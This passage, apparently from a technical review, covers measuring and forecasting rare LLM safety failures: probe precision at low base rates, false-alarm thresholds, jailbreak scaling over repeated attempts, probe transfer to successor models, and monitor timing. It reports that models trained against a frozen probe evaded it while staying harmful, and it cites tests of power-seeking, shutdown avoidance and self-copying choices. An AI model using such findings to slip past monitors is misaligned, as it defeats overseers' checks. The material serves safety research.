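| 2% | 80% | 8% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 0.4% | 99.9% |

The probe's accuracy is the same in every row, so it doesn't show that precision is falling. At a success rate of 2%, the constant rule is much more accurate than the probe, even though the rule never detects anything.

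Balanced or nearly balanced tests are common. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of systems that look for compromised or faulty agents in records of the agents' actions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The researchers also tested their own detectors, one of which had an AUC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, however, only 7.6% of that detector's alerts would be correct.

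That precision also depended on which harmless sessions were in the test. It ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when the researchers changed only the share of harmless sessions designed to be hard to tell from attacks. A developer's test therefore needs harmless sessions that resemble real traffic, as well as a realistic number of failures.

### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

AUC summarizes performance at every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. Suppose predictor A ranks 80% of failures above every harmless prompt and places the other 20% randomly among the harmless prompts. Predictor B ranks every failure above 90% of the harmless prompts but below the remaining 10%. Both have an AUC of 0.9, but if a developer allows false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, A catches about 80% of failures and B catches none.

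Researchers can set the threshold so that the predictor flags 1% of harmless prompts, then report the share of failures it catches. David and Fomin treat 1% as the false positive rate at which a deployed monitor operates. They cite earlier research in which a probe caught 43% of cases at that rate on unfamiliar data, while the best language model monitor caught about 55%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a detection rate of 43% would give a precision of 4%.

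A predictor with a high AUC can still miss almost every failure at a strict threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, trained a probe to predict whether an agent would follow instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. The probe had an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of 38 cases. The AUC treats each attempt separately, while the threshold applies to groups of up to ten attempts at the same task. One high score among the harmless attempts in a group could cause a false alarm, so the threshold had to be very high.

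False alarms accumulate in any monitor that checks repeatedly, just as successes accumulate over repeated attacks. With a 5% false-alarm rate and ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. If a monitor checks 100 steps of a conversation and may raise a false alarm in only 1% of conversations, it must keep its false-alarm rate to about 0.01% per step. Checks within one conversation are usually correlated, which makes the chance of at least one false alarm lower than it would be if they were independent.

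Strict thresholds also require many harmless cases. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. The chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds α is then at most (1 − α)ᵐ. Gao calculates that keeping this chance below 5% requires 59 cases for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The same formula gives 299 cases for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. One of Gao's datasets had only 23 suitable cases, too few even for a 10% rate, so the alarm stayed off.

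### Recalibrating for a new population

A probe trained on a balanced sample gives probabilities that are far too high where failures are rare. If only the base rate has changed, from π to π′, the correction is

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

On a balanced sample, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of attacks succeed in the population, the odds become 9 × 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.18, a probability of about 16%. If 0.1% succeed, the probability is 0.9%. In logistic regression, this correction changes only the constant w₀, so the ranking of prompts and the AUC stay the same.

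The correction isn't enough if the scores themselves have shifted, as may have happened to Wang and colleagues' probes on unfamiliar datasets. Gao saw a similar mismatch with agents. Thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate at or below 10% gave rates of 19% to 20% on the test data.

When failures are rare, resetting the threshold is easy because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless. A developer can score a large unlabelled sample and put the threshold at the 99th percentile, which gives a false-alarm rate very close to 1%. The developer still needs labelled failures from the new population to measure how many the new threshold catches. No threshold would have helped the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one set of agent records and tested on another, where their AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, about the level of chance.

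### Measuring the base rate

All of these calculations require an estimate of how common failures are. For a model already in use, a developer can have a judge label a random sample of conversations. For a new model, OpenAI's *deployment simulation* replays the openings of conversations that users had with an earlier model and has the new one write the next response. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered predictions for how often it would show 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions from a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

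Sample size limits how rare a failure this method can measure. OpenAI estimated some rates as low as 0.001%, or one event in 100,000 samples. If the true rate is 0.003%, a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the rate is below about 0.003%, but a service with a billion conversations a day could still have up to about 30,000 failures daily.

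### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to extrapolate from a small test to a much larger number of queries. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response sampled for that query shows the behaviour. A model might refuse two queries in every test, even though one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer and the other 1 in a billion. In most of their experiments, they computed the probability of a specific harmful sentence directly from the model's token probabilities, without sampling thousands of responses.

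They convert each elicitation probability p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and assume that the highest scores follow a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψₙ + b

Here ψₙ is the score that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a larger n, and convert the result back to a probability.

For example, suppose that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.001, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 0.01. Increasing n from 100 to 1,000 then reduces −log p by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the line holds, each further tenfold increase in n reduces −log p by a third of its current value, so the forecast elicitation probability for the worst query is about 0.05 among 10,000 queries and 0.13 among 100,000.

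The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which says that the maximum of a large sample usually follows one of three kinds of distribution. A straight line is consistent with one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel by analogy to the scaling laws of model training, so the accuracy of the forecasts is a better reason to trust the method than the theory is.

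They tested it on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. The forecast was within one order of magnitude of the actual value 72% of the time, or 86% when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of those large errors must involve tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

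The forecasts were more accurate in two other experiments. When the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful information, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5, though this test went up to only 10,000 queries. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under many system prompts. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

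The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that the line continues to billions of queries. The test queries also always came from the same source as the later ones, whereas real attackers change their methods when one fails.

The method forecasts how dangerous the worst query will be, but its only inputs are the elicitation probabilities, so a developer can't learn from it whether that query will be a conditional, a role-play or a request in Swahili. Forecasting each kind of query separately would give part of the answer. Jones and colleagues did something similar with two models that write attacks, forecasting which would find the more dangerous query with the same computing budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often, and 79% of the time when the true results differed by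 more than a factor of 100.

The total risk can be high even when the worst query is unlikely to draw a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Another approach is to measure the failure rate in altered, less safe versions of the model that fail often, then extrapolate the trend to the original. The forum post *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes this method but warns that the trend is an empirical pattern and may not hold in other settings.

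### Repeated attempts on the same prompts

An attacker can also keep trying the same request with small random changes. Earlier studies reported that success follows a power law in the number of attempts N. If so, the share of prompts for which every attempt has failed would eventually shrink in proportion to N^−ν, where ν is constant. A developer could then measure ν in a small test and predict that share for a much longer attack.

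In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) found that the exponent varies. He attacked open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with 400 harmful prompts, using up to 10,000 altered versions of each. In one Qwen model, the exponent rose from 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred.

If prompt i has a chance pᵢ of succeeding on each attempt, the share of P prompts that survive N attempts is

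(1/P) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

Easy prompts succeed early, so the prompts that haven't yet succeeded are increasingly the hard ones. In Biroli's model, difficulty varies between prompts in a way that makes the exponent rise slowly instead of staying constant. Eventually only the hardest prompt in the dataset matters, and the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. Suppose one prompt succeeds on 10% of attempts and another on 0.1%. After 100 attempts, the first has almost certainly succeeded, and the rest of the curve depends on the second alone. Biroli found that the exponential starts later when the dataset contains more prompts, which suggests that it comes from the limited number of prompts. Other researchers had attributed it to the models.

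His model, fitted to at most 100 altered versions per prompt, predicted survival at up to 10,000 versions better than a power law did. The absolute success rates are unreliable, because a human check found that only 14% of the answers his main judge flagged were harmful. With a stricter judge, the exponent still rose and the predictions remained accurate.

This doesn't refute Jones and colleagues. Their line describes what happens as the number of different queries grows, whereas Biroli studied repeated attempts on a fixed set. Their forecast also depends on the queries most likely to succeed, while the late part of Biroli's curve depends on those least likely to. But Biroli's work shows how a small dataset can produce a convincing curve that isn't a general law, which is a reason to be cautious about a line fitted to ten points.

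### Detection and early warning

Any warning from a probe that reads the last token of a prompt comes before the model answers, but a monitor that reads the response as the model writes it may raise the alarm only after the failure has begun. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) introduces PREWARN, a procedure that records whether a monitor's first alarm comes before or after the token at which the failure begins. It requires a label for that token in each failure. The researchers used separate data to set the alarm threshold, allowing false alarms on 5% of healthy responses.

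The case study is a model getting stuck repeating itself until it reaches the length limit. This is a fault in text generation, not an alignment failure, but the point where the loop starts is fairly easy to label. The table gives the results for linear probes on three models' own activations. One column gives early warnings as a share of the loops that triggered an alarm, and the next gives the same share for alarms raised at random.

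| Model | AUC | Early warnings | Random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before the loop |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral-7B | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The AUCs are nearly identical, but the Mistral probe usually flags the loop too late to prevent it. A rule that flags the last token of any response that reaches the length limit also has an AUC of 0.999 or more after rounding, but its flag always comes too late to be a warning. On prompts from sources left out of training, the share of early warnings fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral, although both probes still caught almost every loop.

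De Negri and colleagues leave harmful content to future work. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measure when monitors flag harmful actions by agents, using monitors that read the transcript rather than activations. An alarm counts as timely if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and before the attacker's goal is completed. The best monitors had an AUC of 0.95 on attacks that split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, but every monitor they tested did poorly at raising its first alarm within that window. A later alarm can still help investigators, but the agent may already have sent the stolen data.

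## Whether predictors still work on later model versions

Developers often release several models from the same base within months of each other. Collecting labelled failures for each one takes work, so a predictor is more useful if it also works on successor models, which developers make from an earlier model by fine-tuning, distillation or further training.

A predictor can stop working on a later model version for several reasons. If it is a probe, its weights or threshold may no longer fit the new activations. The direction it reads may have moved to another layer, or the new model may compute refusal differently. The new model may also fail on different prompts than the old one did. These possibilities need separate tests, because a probe can still detect harmful requests from the activations of a model that now answers all of them.

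### Reusing a probe unchanged

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos directly tested whether predictors can be reused on later model versions. The study used four base models, which had learned only to continue text, and two successors of each. One successor was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled by training the base model on 800,000 examples selected with its larger model R1.

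For each base model, Tsatsos trained a logistic regression probe to separate the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest from the 250 safe ones, then applied it unchanged to both successors. The probe used activations from one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Each test used types of prompt absent from the probe's training data. Tsatsos also computed the safety direction, which runs from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones, and measured how far it had rotated in each successor.

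| Base model | AUC on base | Change on distilled model | Rotation | Change on chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 35° | −0.006 | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35° | +0.017 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31° | +0.027 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 31° | +0.006 | 17° |

On OR-Bench, which was not used to train the probes, the changes in AUC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The XSTest results for the distilled models are compatible with losses of up to about 0.045. The loss could perhaps be slightly larger, because the test rounds shared most of their training prompts. A small loss is therefore possible, but the probes clearly still worked. Training a new probe on each successor would have raised the AUC on XSTest by only 0.006 to 0.033.

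In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tried models trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations were almost identical to the base models', so the run couldn't test whether a probe still works after a model changes substantially. All the base models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, and all the distilled models were made with one recipe.

### Why a fixed boundary can survive rotation

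A linear probe's score, w · x + b, depends only on how far the activation x lies along w. Suppose the average activations for unsafe and safe prompts differ by 10 units along w in the base model, but by 8.7 units along w and 5 units at right angles to it in the successor. The safety direction has then rotated by 30 degrees, but the probe still captures 87% of the difference. If activations in both classes have the same spread in every direction, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation available in the successor, where θ is the angle of rotation.

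The effect on AUC is smaller still. For two bell-shaped distributions of scores with equal spread,

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where d′ is the distance between the class averages divided by the spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A new probe trained on the distilled Llama model had an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.09. A rotation of 35 degrees would reduce d′ to 1.71 and the AUC to about 0.89. The old probe actually scored 0.897.

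Training can also rotate the safety direction by adding to it. If the class averages still differ by 10 units along w and now also differ by 5.8 units at right angles to it, the direction has again rotated by 30 degrees, but the old probe works as well as before. A new probe could also use the extra difference. This fits the finding that new probes trained on the successors always did better than the original probes had done on the base models.

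How far a probe's direction rotates is a poor guide to whether the probe will transfer. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts. The size of the rotation also didn't predict the change in AUC. Developers would learn more by running the old probe on labelled prompts in the new model than by comparing directions.

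### What the transferred probes detect

A text-only classifier's scores don't change from one model to the next, so a transferred probe is useful only if it still outperforms that classifier. On XSTest, the best text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.728, and the original probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20 for the original probes and about 0.07 to 0.19 after transfer to the distilled models. The probes kept their advantage, but it was small on some models.

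Their false alarms were a bigger problem. At the default threshold, the base-model probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those prompts. The AUCs barely changed, so the scores must have shifted upwards relative to the threshold, a change that a developer who checked only the AUC would miss.

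Tsatsos measured how well harmful requests could be detected but did not record how the models answered them. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that after fine-tuning destroyed the models' refusals, probes from the original models still mostly ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with AUCs of 0.750 to 0.995, but their fixed thresholds often failed. A harm probe can therefore still score well on a model that has become much more dangerous.

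Jailbreak success is harder to predict on a later model version, because new safety training is meant to change which attacks succeed. Probes for jailbreak success often failed on held-out attack types even on the same model, so the results for harm probes give little reason to expect success probes to transfer to later versions.

### Changes in how refusal works

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on chains of reasoning that justify the decision, and preference optimization, which trains the model to favour better responses over worse ones. Training on reasoning produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in every model, and the model's architecture affected how reliably steering could change refusals. A refusal predictor may therefore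 fail on a later version trained with a different method, even if both versions refuse the same requests.

Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can also change where researchers find the refusal direction. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied chat models that other developers had adapted to medicine, law or finance. They searched each model for its best refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues had done, and found that its layer and token position could change after fine-tuning. The best direction came from the last token of the prompt in the original Llama-2 7B chat model, but from the fifth-last in a medical version.

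They then tested which direction still controlled refusals in the medical version by editing a layer's weights W:

W′ = W + α r rᵀ W

This amplifies the part of the layer's output along the refusal direction r and leaves the rest unchanged. The table shows how often an automated jailbreak attack succeeded.

| Refusal direction from | Layer edited | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | None | 31% |
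| Original model | Layer found in the medical model | 4% |
| Original model | Layer found in the original model | 20% |
| Medical model | Layer found in the medical model | 25% |
| Medical model | Layer found in the original model | 27% |

The original direction worked best, but only at the new layer, so a developer who reuses a direction should try it at several layers. The formula, as written, doesn't scale r to length 1, so a longer direction also makes a stronger edit, which could explain part of the gap between the two directions. The detailed comparison covers one model. In that model, all the directions Chhabra and colleagues examined, including the original, separated harmful from harmless prompts less well after the medical fine-tuning. A direction can therefore keep its effect on behaviour while becoming a weaker detector.

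Results for sparse autoencoder features are also mixed. Tsatsos cites a study in which an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's ability to predict the next word, almost as much as an autoencoder trained on the chat model. On an early Gemma model, however, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Another study Tsatsos cites found that features from base models stayed relevant in chat models but became active in different patterns. A predictor that relies on how often a feature is active would then need recalibration.

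### Persona directions during pretraining

Some directions appear long before a model is trained to be an assistant. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues looked for directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 versions of OLMo-3 7B saved at different points in pretraining. They had each version continue stories about a character with the trait and stories about a character with the opposite trait, then computed the direction as the difference between the average activations for the two sets.

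Directions that could steer behaviour appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although the direction for humour took much longer to develop than the one for evil. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the direction for the same trait at the end of pretraining, but they still steered the final chat model towards that trait. A similarity of 0.3 is far above chance, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

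How much the directions affected behaviour depended on the later training. Preference optimization did the most to weaken steering with the evil and sycophantic directions, and the reinforcement learning that followed weakened it only slightly further. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found broadly similar results in Apertus-8B.

These experiments test steering, so they don't show whether an early sycophancy direction predicts when the final model will be sycophantic. The best direction for steering often differs from the best one for detection. To test prediction, researchers could score the same conversations with directions from several model versions and use AUC to compare how well each direction predicts sycophantic replies from the final model.

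### Training a model against a probe

A developer with a good probe may want to use it to train the next model, by rewarding activations that the probe scores as safe. But the model may learn to evade the probe without behaving any better. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, tested this on two models that complied with harmful requests: Mistral 7B, which had little or no refusal training, and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been removed.

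The training minimized

L = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β · KL

where z is the probe's score for a token and positive values indicate harm. The penalty disappears once the score falls to −1. The KL term measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary answers have moved from the original's, which discourages the training from damaging the model's abilities.

The researchers either froze the probe or kept refitting it as the model changed. The table shows the average harmfulness of the answers to 40 harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

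| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Against one frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Against one updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Against 16 updated nonlinear probes | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With the frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers. Activations for harmful and harmless answers had both shifted to the safe side of the probe's boundary, but a new linear probe could still separate them. The old probe had the wrong threshold, much as probes do on an unfamiliar dataset, but here training had pushed the scores across it.

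The updated probes had to rotate by up to about 90 degrees to follow the model, much further than the safety direction did in the distilled models. After the model was trained against these probes, new linear probes for harmfulness had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training, so monitoring was still possible, but only with a new probe.

Training against updated probes also changed how the models responded to harmful requests. The retrained models explicitly refused at most 1% of them. They usually reinterpreted the request, pretended to comply without supplying anything useful, or produced broken text. For example, the Llama model answered a request about bombs with a recipe for a "bomb dish". A predictor of refusal would have almost no refusals to predict, and a judge that looks for refusal phrases would count these harmless answers as successful attacks.

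The improvement was also easily lost. The researchers fine-tuned four of the retrained Llama models on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations. In the best of them, the harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, and the other three lost their safety too. The standard Llama 3 8B chat model went from 0.11 to 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. The probe-trained models were small modifications of a model without refusals, so further training may have overridden the modification, but *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* didn't test that explanation. A harmless update can evidently change a model's failure rate sharply, so developers should remeasure that rate after every update.

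### Whether different models fail on the same inputs

A developer can test a slice on any new model without access to its activations. The slice's failure rate carries over only if the models share the weakness. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) studied this for ordinary abilities, using 18 models and 2,664 questions on knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions. It kept the 1,253 questions that at least one leading model got wrong.

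He represented each question by its text embedding and by a list showing which models had passed or failed it, then joined the two:

z = [α · text, (1 − α) · pass/fail]

With α = 0.1, so that the pass/fail list dominated, the clustering algorithm found 25 groups and left 3% of the questions unassigned, compared with 15 groups and 45% unassigned when it used the text alone. Most of the 25 groups combined questions from different tests, such as general knowledge and programming. Saban concludes that knowing which models fail on a question is more useful for organizing failures than knowing what the question says.

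Missing data weaken this conclusion. Twelve of the 18 models had no results for three of the six tests, and he filled each gap with the model's average. Each of these models therefore has the same value for every question in those three tests, which makes the questions look alike however the models would have answered.

Predicting the results of a model left out of the clustering is a better test. Predictions of whether the left-out model would fail at least half the questions in a group had an AUC of 0.88 when based on the most similar remaining model, and 0.74 when based on a majority vote of the remaining models. The collection includes close relatives such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so this is some evidence that related models share weaknesses. But accuracy varied widely, and for one older model the predictions were no better than guessing.

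The groups could also reduce the number of questions needed to check a new release. Saban's estimate of a model's weakest areas ordered about 90% of pairs of groups correctly when it used 50 questions spread across the groups, compared with 67% when it used 50 random questions. With 100 questions, spreading them evenly across the original tests worked slightly better than spreading them across the groups.

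It is less certain that models share weaknesses when it comes to alignment failures, because companies make different choices about what their models should refuse. In 2023, Kour and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.26 between models' harm scores, so one model's scores explained no more than 7% of the variation in another's. But a noisy judge lowers such correlations. If half the variation in each model's scores were noise, a measured correlation of 0.26 would mean a true one of 0.52. Kour and colleagues had also selected many of the attacks for being hard, which reduces the differences between attacks and can lower the correlation further.

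Later results suggest that different models fail on some of the same prompts. In the study of 16 commercial models in ten languages, a prompt's failure rate in the other model families predicted failures in a new family well. That study pooled repeated answers from many models, which removes much of the noise found in a comparison of two models. In the grammar study, the conditional form was also the most successful on all 16 open models. But when a larger request came first, compliance rose in one company's model and fell in another's, so developers can't assume that a condition found in one model will hold in the next.

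A later version of a model should have more in common with its predecessor than an unrelated model does. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that a base model's activations partly predict which attacks on it will also work on its fine-tuned versions. This is a good reason to test an open model's known failures on any model built from it.

### Estimating a new model's overall susceptibility

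Even without knowing which prompts will fail, a developer can use earlier models to estimate how vulnerable a new one is. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, collected answers from 82 models by 24 providers and used 79 of them for prediction. They gave every model the same m prompts, turned the answers into embeddings, and measured the distance between models i and k as

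D(i, k) = ‖μᵢ − μₖ‖ / √m

where μᵢ contains the embeddings of all of model i's answers. They then placed the models in an eight-dimensional space that preserves these distances as well as possible, and predicted a new model's attack success rate from its position.

Each of 200 trials used 50 models to make predictions about the other 29. With 50 prompts instead of the 2,622 in a full evaluation, the position alone identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.87, where guessing would give about 0.25. Combining it with the success rate on those 50 prompts raised the figure to 0.94.

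Similarity to other models helped most when there were very few prompts. The combined estimate gave the attack success rate measured on the new model an average weight of 17% with one prompt and 84% with 50. Harmless prompts were about as useful for measuring similarity between models as a typical category of harmful prompts, so a developer could get a rough warning without sending any attacks.

The main judge counted any answer of at least 10 characters without a standard refusal phrase as a success, even if the answer was useless. A language model judge ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.87. Helm and colleagues also divided the models at random, so later versions could help predict earlier ones. This is a more serious limitation for predicting new releases, because a developer has only the earlier versions to predict from. Saban cites a study of ordinary benchmarks in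 which predictions based on similarity became less accurate for models stronger than those already tested. Predicting each model using only those released before it would show whether the same happens with jailbreaks.

### Rerunning old failures on a new release

The most direct way to test whether a slice persists is to run the same prompts on successive releases of one product. This comparison is easy to get wrong because prompts chosen because they failed once will fail less often the second time, even if the model has not changed.

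Suppose a model fails half the time on 100 prompts and 5% of the time on another 900. A single run will produce about 95 failures, 50 from the first set and 45 from the second. If the developer reruns those 95 on the same model, only about 27 will fail again. A new release identical to the old one would therefore appear to have fixed 71% of the failures. It would also fail on about 68 of the 905 prompts that had passed. The developer should instead rerun both the old and the new model on all 1,000 prompts, with several answers to each.

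Comparing model versions also requires keeping the same judge. In the experiments on training against probes, switching to a newer version of the judge model raised the average harmfulness score of one unchanged Llama model from 0.05 to 0.09. A developer who updated the judge and the product together could mistake that increase for a loss of safety.

Old prompts are also a poor test if the developer has trained the new model on them. The model may have learned to refuse those prompts but still fail on others in the same slice, so the developer needs new prompts that fit the slice's description. The developer also needs prompts from outside the slice. For example, safety examples in mixed grammatical forms protected Llama against conditionals, but they left it more vulnerable to plain commands than examples phrased only as commands did. A test limited to conditionals would have shown a large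 improvement and missed the greater vulnerability to commands.
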